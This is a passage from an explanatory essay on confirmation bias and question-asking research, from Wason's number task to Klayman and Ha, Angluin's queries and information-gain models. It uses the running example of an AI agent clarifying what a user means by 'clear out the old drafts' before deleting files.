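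Participants strongly preferred useful questions. They nearly always chose a useful question that the creature they had in mind would answer "no" over a fairly useless one that it would answer "yes". They had a weaker preference for questions to which "yes" would support the hypothesis. By Rusconi's calculation, these made up 60.1 per cent of the questions they chose, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference.

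That preference shows most clearly when two questions are equally useful. Only 10 per cent of Gloms wear hula hoops, compared with 50 per cent of Fizos, so a "no" about hula hoops is as good a sign of a Glom as a "yes" about gurgling. McKenzie explains that people testing whether a creature is a Glom still tend to ask about gurgling. Rusconi describes an experiment in which 30 volunteers had to work out which of two decks a card had come from by asking what shapes were on it. For every question to which "yes" would support the hypothesis, there was an equally useful one to which "no" would support it. The volunteers chose the "yes" version 375 times out of 480, or 78 per cent of the time. So people seem to look first for a question that separates the hypotheses, and to choose the confirming version when it is just as useful.

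These experiments made the task easier than usual, because the participants could see both hypotheses and all the percentages. Doherty and colleagues argue that people handle such information well when they are given it but often fail to look for it when it is missing. They describe a 1982 experiment in which Kern and Doherty asked 65 advanced medical students to decide between two invented diseases. In one problem, the students knew that the patient had a fever and a rash, and that 84 per cent of people with disease A get the rash. They could uncover one of three other figures. The only useful one was the percentage of people with disease B who get the rash, because a rash doesn't help to tell the diseases apart if both cause it equally often. Each student did two such problems, and only 11 students chose the right figure both times, compared with about seven expected from guessing.

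Mentioning the alternative can help. In an experiment by Trope and Mackie (1987), which Doherty and colleagues also describe, people wrote questions that separated the hypotheses only when the instructions named an alternative. Burchell's question writers also wrote more neutral questions when they saw both personality profiles, averaging 5.9 out of nine, compared with 4.8 for those who saw only one. Neutral questions included open questions and ones offering a choice between the two traits. But Snyder and Campbell (1980) found no benefit from adding to each profile a description of what such people are not like. Their participants chose questions from a list, so they may have had less chance to use the extra information.

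An agent that has to interpret "clear out the old drafts" is more like the medical students than like the visitors to the planet, because nobody gives it a table of the four possible meanings. It has to think of archiving as a possibility before it can look for a question that separates archiving from deletion.

### Saying "yes" too easily

Choosing the "yes" version of two equally useful questions does no harm if the creature answers truthfully, but it can with people, because of acquiescence. Survey researchers have measured this by asking one group whether they agree with a statement and another group whether they agree with its opposite. If acquiescence had no effect, the share who agreed with the statement should roughly match the share who disagreed with its opposite. In their handbook chapter *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2010) report that across ten studies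 an average of 52 per cent agreed with a statement but only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. Several other methods gave effects of a similar size, and Krosnick and Presser put the average effect at about ten per cent.

One of those methods compares a confirming question with a contrastive one. Researchers asked some people whether they agreed with a view, and offered others the same view alongside a competing one. Across eight studies, 14 per cent more people on average endorsed the view when it was presented alone. This is partly because people are polite, and partly because it takes less effort to think of a reason why a statement might be true than to go on and look for reasons why it might not be.

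Interviews give less clear evidence. Swann and Giuliano cite an unpublished study by Wyer, Strack and Fuhrman in which people answered "yes" to 82 per cent of questions about extraversion, such as whether they thought they were popular. Other people answered "yes" to 74 per cent of questions about introversion, such as whether they ever felt ill at ease and awkward. Most people could truthfully say that they are fairly popular and that they sometimes feel awkward, so they would answer "yes" to such questions even without acquiescence, especially when the word "ever" makes a single occasion enough.

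The survey figures may not carry over to an assistant's questions either. Most survey items ask for an opinion on something the respondent may never have considered, and the answer has no consequences for them. A user who reads "Should I delete all the old drafts?" usually has a view and something to lose, which should make a careless "yes" less common. But the user may also be busy, and may assume that the assistant has understood. The ten per cent figure is a reasonable reminder that the problem exists, but it doesn't estimate how often users approve the wrong thing. An asker who expects any acquiescence should trust a "yes" somewhat less than a "no".

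### Offering a guess

Confirming questions may invite careless agreement, but Dardenne and Leyens argued in 1995 that asking them is a social skill. They used the term "matching question" for one that fits the asker's idea of the other person. In Rusconi's account of their argument, asking an introvert whether she likes reading poetry by herself sounds more sympathetic than asking whether she likes crowded concerts. It suggests that the asker has paid attention, and it helps the conversation run smoothly. She can still say "no", and the asker then learns that the idea was wrong.

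People also offer guesses when they have trouble understanding each other. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) studied recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families. On average, someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said about once every 1.4 minutes. Listeners in every language did this in the same three ways. They showed only that there was a problem ("Huh?"), asked about the unclear part ("Who?"), or offered an interpretation for the speaker to accept or correct ("You mean Anna?").

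Listeners tended to use the most specific of these that they could. Someone who had caught nothing had to say "Huh?", but someone with a good idea of what the speaker meant usually offered it. This saves the speaker work, because "You mean Anna?" needs only a "yes" or another name, whereas "Huh?" makes the speaker repeat or rephrase everything. Offering a guess also shows the speaker how much the listener has understood.

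"You mean Anna?" and "You want the drafts deleted?" are both confirming questions. In ordinary conversation, asking one is often the easiest way to let the other person correct a guess, so it need not be a sign of bias. An assistant that learned to ask questions from human conversation could pick up the habit without any tendency to protect its own beliefs.

The comparison has limits. A speaker who hears "You mean Anna?" knows whom they meant and will notice if the guess is wrong, but a user who typed "clear out the old drafts" may not have thought about `costs_draft` at all. The guess is then partly a suggestion, and a "yes" may mean only that deletion sounds reasonable.

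### When "no" comes with the right answer

A cooperative person rarely answers with just "no". If the agent asks, "Should I delete all the old drafts?", a user who wants something else will probably reply, "No, only the ones we've replaced" or "No, put them in the archive." Linguists call an answer over-informative when it gives more than the "yes" or "no" literally requested.

People tend to fit such answers to what the asker seems to want. *Why do you ask? Good questions provoke informative answers* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) models an answerer who infers the asker's goal from a question and chooses a reply that helps with it. The paper compares this model with people's behaviour in a question-and-answer game and finds that people do use questions as clues to the asker's interests. *Overinformative question answering by humans and machines* (Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2023) reports two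 experiments on what people add to a "yes" or "no". Participants chose additions that were relevant to what the asker seemed to want, and changed them when the situation suggested a different goal.

People may correct a wrong assumption for personal reasons too. Swann and Giuliano point out that people prefer others to see them as they see themselves, so someone who senses that an interviewer has the wrong impression may go out of their way to correct it.

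For these reasons, confirming questions work better in conversation than in Wason's number task, where a "no" could not include a correction such as "but any rising numbers will do". If an agent asks "Should I delete all the old drafts?", a bare "no" leaves three of the four readings, but "No, put them in the archive" leaves one. The agent then learns as much as it would have from an open question, and if its guess had been right, the user would have had less to write.

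A "yes" is less useful than a "no" in both settings, because it was often uninformative in the laboratory and may be false in conversation. People offer help after a wrong guess, but a user who says "yes" because they misread the question or want to be agreeable has no correction to offer, so the asker doesn't get that help when they most need it.

Whether a user can help also depends on how much of the hypothesis the question reveals. The agent that reads "old drafts" as the files with "draft" in their names might ask, "Should I delete `report_draft_1`?" The user will say "yes" and has no reason to mention `budget_v1`, since nothing in the question suggests that the agent has overlooked it. The agent is then in much the same position as the student who proposed 8-10-12. If it instead asks, "Should I delete the files with 'draft' in their names?", the user can see the rule and is far more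 likely to reply, "No, `costs_draft` is still in use, but you can get rid of `budget_v1`."

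## 1987: Klayman and Ha show when positive tests can falsify

Asking about a file can expose a misunderstanding only if the agent and the user disagree about that file. Whether a positive or a negative test is more likely to find such a file depends on how the hypothesised set (the files the agent thinks should go) overlaps with the target set (the files the user wants gone). In 1987 Klayman and Ha worked through the ways the two sets can be related and concluded that positive testing, which many psychologists since Wason had treated as a failing, is often the better way to find a mistake.

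### Five ways a guess can relate to the truth

Suppose someone doing Wason's number task guesses that the rule is "increasing by two". The table lists five possible true rules, each related to that guess in a different way, and gives a triple that would falsify the guess if one exists.

| The guess is | True rule | Positive test that falsifies it | Negative test that falsifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
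| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | None | 2-4-7 |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers, rising | 1-3-5 | None |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | 1-3-5 | 4-6-2 |
| Disjoint | Decreasing numbers | Any | 6-4-2 |
| Identical | Increasing by two | None | None |

In Wason's own task the guess is too narrow, so only a negative test can reveal the mistake. When the guess is too broad, only a positive test can reveal it. If the guess is "numbers that increase by two" and the rule is "consecutive even numbers", a triple that doesn't fit the guess can't fit the rule either. A person who ran only negative tests would therefore get the expected "no" every time and never learn that the guess was wrong.

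When the sets merely overlap, either kind of test can falsify the guess. When they are disjoint, every positive test falsifies it. If the guess is identical to the true rule, no test can. Klayman and Ha thought the disjoint case unlikely in Wason's task, because the experimenter begins with a triple that fits the rule. The 2001 version with "decreasing numbers" produced the disjoint case by beginning with a triple that broke the rule.

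The same relations can arise in the project folder. Suppose the agent takes "old drafts" to mean the files with "draft" in their names, but the user also wants to delete scratch data, such as a file called `scratch_1`. The agent's reading is too narrow. The user will answer "yes" to "Should I delete `report_draft_1`?" and to the same question about every other draft. Asking "Should I delete `scratch_1` too?" exposes the error, because the user will also say "yes" to a file that the agent's reading leaves out.

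If the user wants to delete only the drafts that a later version has replaced, the agent's reading is too broad. Asking about the drafts will reveal this once the agent gets to `costs_draft`, but asking about files without "draft" in their names never will. The reading could also be disjoint from what the user wants, for example if every file with "draft" in its name is still in use and the user meant old numbered versions such as `budget_v1`. The first question about a draft would then get a "no".

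An agent that asks only about drafts can't tell whether its reading is exactly right or too narrow, because the user would answer "yes" every time in either case.

### The chance of finding a mistake

The agent can't know which relation holds without knowing what the user wants. Klayman and Ha showed that it can still judge which kind of test is more likely to falsify its hypothesis, using two quantities it may be able to estimate. These are p(t), the share of all cases in the target set, and p(h), the share in the hypothesised set.

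Let z+ be the chance that a positive test of a randomly chosen case falsifies the hypothesis, and z- the chance that a negative test does. A positive test falsifies when a case in the hypothesised set turns out not to be a target, so z+ is the share of the hypothesised set that lies outside the target set:

z+ = 1 − p(t and h) / p(h)

Here p(t and h) is the share of all cases that belong to both sets. It equals the share that are targets, minus the targets that the hypothesis misses. A share 1 − p(h) of all cases lies outside the hypothesised set, and a fraction z- of those are targets, so:

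p(t and h) = p(t) − z- × (1 − p(h))

Putting this into the first equation gives:

z+ = 1 − p(t) / p(h) + z- × (1 − p(h)) / p(h)

If the two sets are equally large, p(h) equals p(t), the first two terms cancel, and the result is much simpler:

z+ = z- × (1 − p(t)) / p(t)

The last fraction is greater than one when p(t) is less than a half. So if the two sets are the same size but not identical, positive tests are more likely than negative tests to find the mistake when the target set covers less than half of all cases.

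For example, suppose a folder holds 1,000 files. The user wants to delete 100 of them, the agent has picked out 100, and 60 files are on both lists. The agent's list includes 40 files that the user wants to keep, so z+ is 40/100, or 0.40. The agent has also missed 40 files that the user wants to delete. These are among the 900 it would leave alone, so z- is 40/900, or about 0.044. A positive test is nine times as likely to expose a mistake. If the agent chose which files to ask about at random, it would need two or three positive tests on average to find an error, or about 22 negative ones.

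The agent has made 40 mistakes of each kind, but the missed files are harder to find because they are mixed in with so many correct ones. Klayman and Ha compare this to looking for AIDS patients among people believed not to be at risk.

In the six-file folder described earlier, the agent's list and the user's list each held three files, with two in common. The user's list, which is the target set, covered half the folder, so positive and negative tests were equally good, each with a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake. If the folder also held 994 finished files that the user wanted to keep, a positive test would still have a one-in-three chance, but a negative test would have one chance in 997.

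Klayman and Ha argue that people usually test hypotheses about minorities, such as people with schizophrenia, who make up less than one per cent of the population. If 80 per cent of a population had some disease, they suggest, researchers would instead ask what made the other 20 per cent immune. McKenzie reports some direct evidence for this from a 2001 experiment, in which people tended, often strongly, to phrase "if … then" hypotheses in terms of rare events. Requests to an assistant don't always follow this pattern. A user who says "delete everything except the final versions" may be describing most of the folder, and the assistant should then test its interpretation on the files it plans to keep.

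These calculations assume that every answer is correct, but Klayman and Ha also analysed tasks in which some answers are wrong. The tester should then choose the kind of test whose chance of a surprising answer most exceeds its rate of unavoidable error. If users are equally unreliable about both kinds of file, the comparison gives the same result as before.

### Why Wason's rule still defeats positive tests

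The rule in Wason's task, "increasing numbers", also covers a minority of triples, about one in six, because three different numbers can be arranged in six orders and only one is increasing. Positive tests should therefore have an advantage, yet in this task they can never falsify the hypothesis "increasing by two".

They fail because the two sets differ greatly in size. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 make a million possible triples. Of these, 161,700 increase, but only 96 increase by two each time. All 96 belong to the target set, so z+ is zero. A negative test can hit any of the other 161,604 increasing triples, so z- is about 0.16. A random triple would expose the mistake about one time in six, and four random triples would do so about half the time. Wason's unsuccessful students tested nearly four triples on average before announcing a wrong rule.

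The full equation also covers sets of different sizes. When the target set covers less than half of all cases, positive tests keep their advantage if the hypothesised set is larger than the target set but covers no more than half of all cases. If the hypothesised set is smaller than the target set, either kind of test may be better, depending on how the sets overlap. An asker who is unsure about the size of the target set should therefore worry more about guessing too small than about guessing somewhat too large.

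Klayman and Ha thought that people would seldom trust a hypothesis much if they believed it covered far too many or far too few cases. That is reasonable for a doctor who knows roughly how common a disease is. Wason's students had no such estimate, and the example 2-4-6 suggested a set that was much too small. An agent may have a clue to the right size of the set. If the user wants to free up half of the disk and the drafts take up a twentieth of it, the agent's interpretation of the request is probably too narrow, and it should ask about files other than drafts.

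### Starting from a known example

Klayman and Ha also describe the reverse test, in which the tester takes a known target and checks whether it fits the hypothesis, rather than taking a case that fits the hypothesis and checking whether it is a target. For example, a researcher with a theory about the causes of schizophrenia could check whether people with the diagnosis have the history that the theory predicts.

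This finds the same mistakes as a negative test, the targets that the hypothesis has missed, but it searches only the targets instead of everything outside the hypothesis. In the folder of 1,000 files, the agent has missed 40 of the 100 files that the user wants to delete, so a random example from the user's list would expose the mistake 40 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent for a negative test. The difference is larger still in Wason's task. Only 96 of the 161,700 increasing triples fit the rule "increasing by two", so a second example, drawn at random, would almost certainly have exposed the error.

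Wason's students couldn't ask for another example, but an agent can ask, "Could you name a file you'd like to get rid of?" If the user answers "`scratch_1`", the agent knows that its reading is too narrow. However, users don't choose at random. Someone who has just asked for help with "old drafts" will probably name `report_draft_1`, which is as unhelpful as 2-4-6 was. Files that the user has already deleted may be better examples, if the agent can see a record of them and the user deleted them for the same purpose.

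Klayman and Ha left open whether people adjust their tests to the size of the target set. Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) studied this in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*. They had people sort 64 drawings of plankton into those rich in an invented substance and those poor in it. Participants could ask to see labelled examples of either kind, and knew in advance whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the plankton were rich. In all three conditions, the most common approach was to ask for equal numbers of each. Among participants with a preference, more asked mainly for rich examples when rich plankton were rare, and for poor examples when poor plankton were rare.

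Some preference for the named category remained, since 52 per cent of all requests were for rich plankton even though the design was symmetrical. The adjustment was clear only in the rounds with the highest scores, so it may describe people who understood the task well rather than people in general. Similarly, Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016) found in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search* that people asked for less positive evidence as the hypotheses grew larger, and were more likely to ask for negative evidence when the hypotheses were large. People can evidently move away from positive tests when they have reason to. The plankton sorters had a good reason because their instructions gave the size of the target set, which a request like "clear out the old drafts" does not.

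### When one mistake costs more than the other

A tester may care more about one kind of error than another. Positive tests can reveal false positives, which are cases the hypothesis wrongly includes, and negative tests can reveal false negatives, which are cases it wrongly leaves out. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent. Doctors dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should re-examine people who tested negative, because an untreated case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

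For an agent that deletes files, a false positive is a lost file and a false negative is leftover clutter. It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask about the files it is about to delete, even if its reading of the request is more likely to be too narrow than too broad. But if the user wants to remove confidential files from a folder before sending it to a client, one missed file could do serious harm, so the agent should ask about the files it plans to leave in.

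Sometimes people can learn about only one kind of error. Klayman and Ha discuss an analysis by Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) of decisions such as university admissions. A panel can see how the students it admitted turned out but learns little about those it rejected, so it will gradually tighten its criteria to avoid repeating its bad admissions, without finding out how many good students it turns away. Similarly, users are likely to complain when an agent deletes a file they wanted to keep, but may never mention a file it should have deleted. If the agent adjusts to complaints, its idea of what they want deleted could keep getting narrower.

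The consequences of a test can also change how people search. Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, gave 62 undergraduates Wason's rule as a story about mixing three chemicals. Half were told that the quantities 2-4-6 had killed a plague-carrying rat, and had to find out which mixtures killed the rats. The others read about a treatment for a parasite that infests elephant calves. They were told that 2-4-6 had killed a calf as well as the parasite, and had to find out which mixtures were lethal to calves. In both stories a mixture killed the animal if each quantity was larger than the one before, but a "yes" was good news in the first story and bad news in the second.

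Eight of the 31 students with the rats found the rule, compared with 16 of the 31 with the calves. The students with the calves also tested more mixtures (12.3 on average, against 7.5), and 62 per cent of their mixtures broke the rule, against 33 per cent. Nobody had told them to falsify anything, but they looked for mixtures that would not fit the rule because they wanted the calves to live.

It isn't clear how much of their success came from the kind of test they ran and how much from running more tests. They did not try significantly more increasing triples with unequal gaps, such as 2-4-7, which would falsify any guess that the gaps must be equal. But they tried more kinds of triple that broke the rule, such as descending ones, and doing so was also associated with success when people had two rules to find.

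### Asking about one file or about the whole reading

Wason's students could ask about only one triple at a time unless they announced a rule. In conversation, an asker can state a whole interpretation at any point and ask whether it is right. Angluin (1988) formally defined both kinds of question in *Queries and Concept Learning*, a paper on how a program could identify an unknown set by questioning a teacher. A membership query asks whether one case belongs to the set. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed set is the right one. If it isn't, the teacher must also give a counterexample, a case that belongs to one of the two sets but not the other.

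An agent may think a user wants only the drafts deleted when the user also wants the scratch data gone. If the agent asks the membership query "Should I delete `report_draft_1`?", the user will answer "yes" even though the agent's reading is too narrow, as happened in Wason's task. "Do you mean only the drafts?" states the whole hypothesis, so the user will answer "no". Both are confirming questions, since the agent expects a "yes" to each, but only the second can expose this mistake.

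The wording matters because a question can cover only half of a hypothesis. Angluin also defines a subset query, which asks whether everything in the proposed set belongs to the target set, and a superset query, which asks whether the proposed set contains every target. The table shows how a careful user would answer each kind of question if the agent's reading were "the drafts".

| Question | User means only the replaced drafts | User means the drafts and the scratch data |
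|---|---|---|
| Membership: "Should I delete `report_draft_1`?" | Yes | Yes |
| Subset: "Should I delete all the drafts?" | No | Yes |
| Superset: "Are the drafts the only files you want to delete?" | Yes | No |
| Equivalence: "Should I delete all the drafts and nothing else?" | No | No |

"Should I delete all the drafts?" can't reveal that the agent's reading is too narrow, even though it sounds like a check of the whole reading. A literal-minded user who is thinking only of the replaced drafts could also say "yes" to "Do you mean only the drafts?" Most people would probably take that second question to mean all the drafts and nothing else, but an agent that can delete files would do better to say that explicitly.

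Even a complete statement works only if both sides understand it the same way. A user who calls any replaced version a "draft" will agree to "all the drafts and nothing else", and the agent will then delete `costs_draft` and leave `budget_v1`. The wording "all the files with 'draft' in their names, and nothing else" is clumsier but much harder to misunderstand. Angluin calls the choice of language for describing sets crucial to a learning method's success, although her paper is mainly about other things.

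Equivalence queries can also reduce the number of questions if the asker chooses the proposed set well. Angluin describes a strategy in which the learner proposes all the cases that more than half of the remaining hypotheses include. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those hypotheses, so the learner can settle 16 of them with at most four questions. Suppose the user might mean the drafts, the drafts and scratch data, or the drafts, scratch data and logs. If the agent proposes only the drafts because it thinks that reading most likely, and the user replies, "No, delete `scratch_1` as well", two readings remain. If it proposes the drafts and scratch data, then "yes", "No, keep `scratch_1`" and "No, delete the logs too" each leave only one. The strategy requires a counterexample, because a bare "no" would eliminate only the proposed reading.

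Angluin warns that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly. A user can easily say whether one file should go, but to approve a rule for 1,000 files they would have to think of every exception. Angluin suggests checking randomly chosen cases instead, but an agent would have to ask about 59 files to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that its reading is wrong for 5 per cent of all the files.

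A list is quicker to check, but the agent has to decide what to put on it. Listing the files it plans to delete amounts to running every positive test at once. The user can spot `costs_draft` and take it off the list, which prevents the more serious mistake. But the list contains no negative tests, so a user who also wanted the scratch data deleted has to notice that `scratch_1` is missing. To catch that mistake too, the agent should also show the files it plans to keep, or at least the ones it was least sure about.

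## 1994 to 2019: measuring a question by information and by value

Klayman and Ha judged a test by its chance of showing that a hypothesis is wrong, but an asker usually also wants to know what is right. Suppose the agent in the project folder assigns a probability of 0.50 to "delete all", 0.25 to "archive all", 0.15 to "delete only replaced versions" and 0.10 to "list for review", and exactly one of these readings is correct. The agent could ask "Do you want them all deleted?" or "Which of the four do you want?" Each question has a 50% chance of showing that "delete all" is wrong. But a bare "no" to the first question leaves three possible readings, while any answer to the second leaves one.

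In the 1990s some psychologists began to judge questions by how much the asker could expect to learn. They borrowed the idea from statistics (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018, *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*). Statisticians had been working since the 1950s on how to choose the experiment that would best distinguish between competing hypotheses.

### Entropy and expected information gain

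Entropy measures how uncertain someone is, in bits. A person waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a person who already knows the result has none. To calculate it, one multiplies each possibility's probability p by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p and adds up the results:

H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

For the four readings of "clear out the old drafts", this gives 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32, or 1.74 bits. Four equally likely readings would give 2 bits.

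The information gained from an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. If the user says "yes" to "Do you want them all deleted?", no uncertainty remains and the agent gains all 1.74 bits. If the user says "no", the other three readings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so most of the uncertainty remains and the agent gains only about a quarter of a bit. Because the answer isn't known before asking, the agent averages the two gains, weighted by how likely each answer is. This average is the question's expected information gain, here 1 bit.

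When the user answers reliably and each reading implies one answer, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the answer. For a yes-or-no question, this depends only on the chance of a "yes".

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want them all deleted?" | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| "Do you want them all archived?" | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| "Do you want a list to review?" | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
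| "Which of the four do you want?" | – | 1.74 bits |

The confirming question about deletion yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can yield. If the agent kept naming readings in order of probability, it would need 1.75 questions on average, compared with always needing two if it first asked which pair of readings contained the right one. Starting with the most probable reading is therefore efficient in this case, whatever the agent's motive.

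With eight equally likely readings, asking about just one of them yields only 0.54 bits, because the answer will probably be "no" and leave seven. A question that splits the eight into two groups of four yields 1 bit. The agent can always find the right reading with three such questions, but needs 4.4 on average if it asks about one reading at a time. To split the readings evenly, it has to ask about something that half of them share, such as whether any file should leave the disk, and it may not find a natural way to ask that.

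By this measure, "Do you want them all deleted?" and "Do you want something other than deleting them all?" are worth the same if answers are reliable, because "yes" to one means "no" to the other.

People who had to tell Gloms from Fizos strongly preferred useful questions, and the measure fits this too. With equal numbers of each creature, asking about gurgling or about hula hoops yields 0.15 bits each, while asking about iron ore yields about 0.001 bits. Because gurgling and hula hoops yield the same amount, the measure does not explain why people tended to choose gurgling.

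### Four cards and a rare property

The best-known use of expected information gain in psychology is to defend people who fail another of Wason's tasks, the selection task, which he introduced in 1966. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

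Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the right cards are A and 7. Turning over the 2 can't reveal a violation, because the rule doesn't say that consonants need odd numbers. In a 1970 summary, 46 per cent of people chose A and 2, 33 per cent chose only A, and 4 per cent chose A and 7. As in the number task, people seemed to be failing to look for evidence that would falsify the rule.

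Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that people treat the cards as evidence about a general rule instead of checking four cards for violations. They compared the hypothesis that the rule holds without exception with the hypothesis that the letters and numbers are unrelated, and calculated how much turning over each card should reduce a person's uncertainty about which is true.

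Their everyday example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. Suppose that one person in ten eats tripe, that one in ten of the others feels sick anyway, and that the claim has an even chance of being true.

- Asking a tripe eater whether they feel sick yields 0.76 bits. The answer will certainly be "yes" if the claim is true, but there is only a 10 per cent chance of a "yes" if tripe makes no difference.
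- Asking a sick person whether they ate tripe yields 0.16 bits. About 53 per cent of sick people will have eaten it if the claim is true, compared with 10 per cent otherwise.
- Asking a healthy person whether they ate tripe yields 0.05 bits. A "yes" would disprove the claim, but healthy people will nearly always say "no" because so few people eat tripe.
- Asking someone who avoids tripe whether they feel sick yields nothing, since the claim says nothing about such people.

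The healthy person corresponds to the 7 and the sick person to the 2. So for someone who wants to learn about a general rule, the logically useless card can be more informative than the logically necessary one. This depends on both properties in the rule being uncommon, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. If half of all people ate tripe and half of the others felt sick anyway, asking a healthy person would yield 0.31 bits and asking a sick one only 0.02.

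Oaksford and Chater collected results from 34 versions of the task, with 845 people in all, and compared them with the model's average values over the range of probabilities that counted as rare:

| Card | Needed by logic? | Average share who chose it | Average expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 89% | 0.76 bits |
| 2 | No | 62% | 0.20 bits |
| 7 | Yes | 25% | 0.09 bits |
| K | No | 16% | 0 bits |

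The order is the same in both columns. That is a success for a model with so few parts, though matching the order of four cards is not a very demanding test. Oaksford and Chater themselves say that a good fit shows only that the model organises the data. Whether the behaviour is rational depends on whether the properties people reason about really are rare.

In 1972, the psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed a simpler explanation, that people just pick the cards the rule mentions (described in Jones and Sugden, 2000, *Positive confirmation bias in the acquisition of information*). Evans could test this by adding "not" to the rule. If the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", people still tend to choose the 2, which is now the logically correct card. Oaksford and Chater's model can also accommodate this result. "Not a 2" describes a large group of cards, so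 the property in the second half of the rule is no longer rare, and looking for an exception becomes more useful.

Other critics attacked the mathematics. Evans and Over argued that the measure was the wrong standard of rationality and that the model could not fit some experiments in which probabilities varied. Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that using an equivalent measure answered Evans and Over's first objection, that a modified model fitted the experiments, and that their assumptions made sense psychologically and as a standard of reasoning.

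Much of this dispute is about what the question covers. Jones and Sugden point out that if it covers only the four cards on the table, A and 7 are the right choices whatever anyone believes about rarity. The same distinction applies to an agent with a limited set of files. If it wants to know whether its reading of "draft" fits every file in the folder, checking a case that can't reveal an exception doesn't help. If it wants to know what this user generally means by "draft", the files are a sample, and Oaksford and Chater's argument applies.

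### When most of the possibilities are missing from the list

To split the possibilities in half, the asker must know what they are. In Wason's number task, nobody can list every rule the experimenter might have in mind. Perfors and Navarro studied what someone should do after thinking of only a few of the possible rules in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (2009). They published a fuller version of the argument in 2011.

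They call a rule sparse if it covers only a small share of all cases. Among the numbers from 1 to 1,000, "divisible by 12" is sparse but "even" is not. The best test is a number that fits half the remaining rules. But if most rules are sparse, a number picked without regard to them will fit far fewer than half, so the answer will usually be "no". The asker can partly correct for this by choosing a number that fits the rules they have thought of.

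Perfors and Navarro simulated a game with 128 possible rules, each covering about a fifth of the cases, in which the player could think of seven rules at a time. On average, a test fits about 24 of the other 121 rules, so a test that also fits all seven fits about 31 of the 128 and yields 0.80 bits. A test that fits about half of the seven yields 0.75 bits, and one that fits none of them yields 0.70. Positive testing therefore yields modestly more information than the alternatives. A player who could list all 128 rules would gain a full bit from each test and identify the rule in seven tests.

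The advantage shrinks as the player eliminates rules. Once the player can think of all the remaining rules, splitting them in half is best. Over a whole game in the simulation, a player who always split the seven rules in half was slightly more likely to find the answer than one who only ran positive tests. Both did far better than a player who ran negative tests.

To test whether people's rules are sparse, Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that could pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. They listed 70 different rules, including "numbers written with straight lines only" and "lively-feeling numbers". Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83 per cent covered no more than a fifth of the numbers. But every sparse rule has an opposite that is not sparse, such as "not prime", and Perfors and Navarro rely on the assumption that people find these opposites less plausible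 because they take longer to express.

Their argument also assumes that the rules are independent, so the asker cannot learn whether a number fits one rule from whether it fits another. The rules in Wason's task are not independent, because any triple that fits "increasing by two" also fits "increasing numbers". Testing 8-10-12 may therefore eliminate many rules that the student has not thought of, such as "numbers below ten", but it cannot eliminate "increasing numbers", the rule that matters most.

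Requests to an agent create the same problem. Most readings of "clear out the old drafts" may cover only a few of the user's files, but nearly all readings include `report_draft_1`, because the user's words describe it. Asking about that file would rule out hardly any readings, even counting those the agent has not thought of. The case for positive testing is stronger for files that the request doesn't clearly include or exclude.

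### Hypotheses that predict one thing

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, considered hypotheses that each make a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. After 2 and 4, for example, "add two" predicts 6 and "double the last number" predicts 8. They proved that the best strategy for such hypotheses is to test what the current one predicts, whether the aim is to gain the most information or to have the best chance of falsifying it.

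Asking about a hypothesis's own prediction is the surest way to falsify it. If "add two" is wrong about the next number, asking "Is it 6?" will always reveal this, while asking "Is it 8?" will do so only if the number is 8. Asking about the most probable prediction is also at least as informative as asking about any other, because a yes-or-no question is most informative when its answer is closest to an even chance. If the leading prediction has a probability of 0.5 or less, it is closer to even than any other. If it has a probability of 0.7, the others share the remaining 0.3, so none of them can be closer.

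The proof assumes that people predict the next event consistently with Bayesian inference (updating probabilities correctly as evidence arrives) and test the hypothesis they think most probable. Austerweil and Griffiths supported these assumptions with four experiments. In two, a simple Bayesian model fit people's predictions about number sequences. In the other two, changing the initial probability of a hypothesis changed which hypothesis people chose to test.

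Whole readings of a request resemble these predictions because only one can be right. An agent that can ask about only one reading should therefore ask about the most likely one. This is a good reason to ask "Do you want them all deleted?" rather than "Do you want them all archived?", but it doesn't cover questions about groups of readings, which work better when there are eight equally likely readings.

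A more recent paper, *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026), defends the bias in how people choose sources of evidence. Its example is a person choosing a newspaper to help decide between two views about energy prices. The paper uses quantum probability, a form of mathematics that physicists developed, to represent sources with different degrees of bias. In this model, a neutral source is best when both views are equally likely, and the best source moves closer to the favoured view as the reader grows more confident. The source that minimises errors is also the one that gives the most information.

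In the model, a source fully aligned with a view always supports it if it is true, so a report against the view from that source would disprove it. In one numerical example, such a source would support the view about 85 per cent of the time even if it were false, and would disprove it the other 15 per cent. A real newspaper that supported its readers' view whatever the facts would give them no information about whether it was true. The defence of friendly sources therefore works only if those sources sometimes report against the view.

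### How people choose tests in practice

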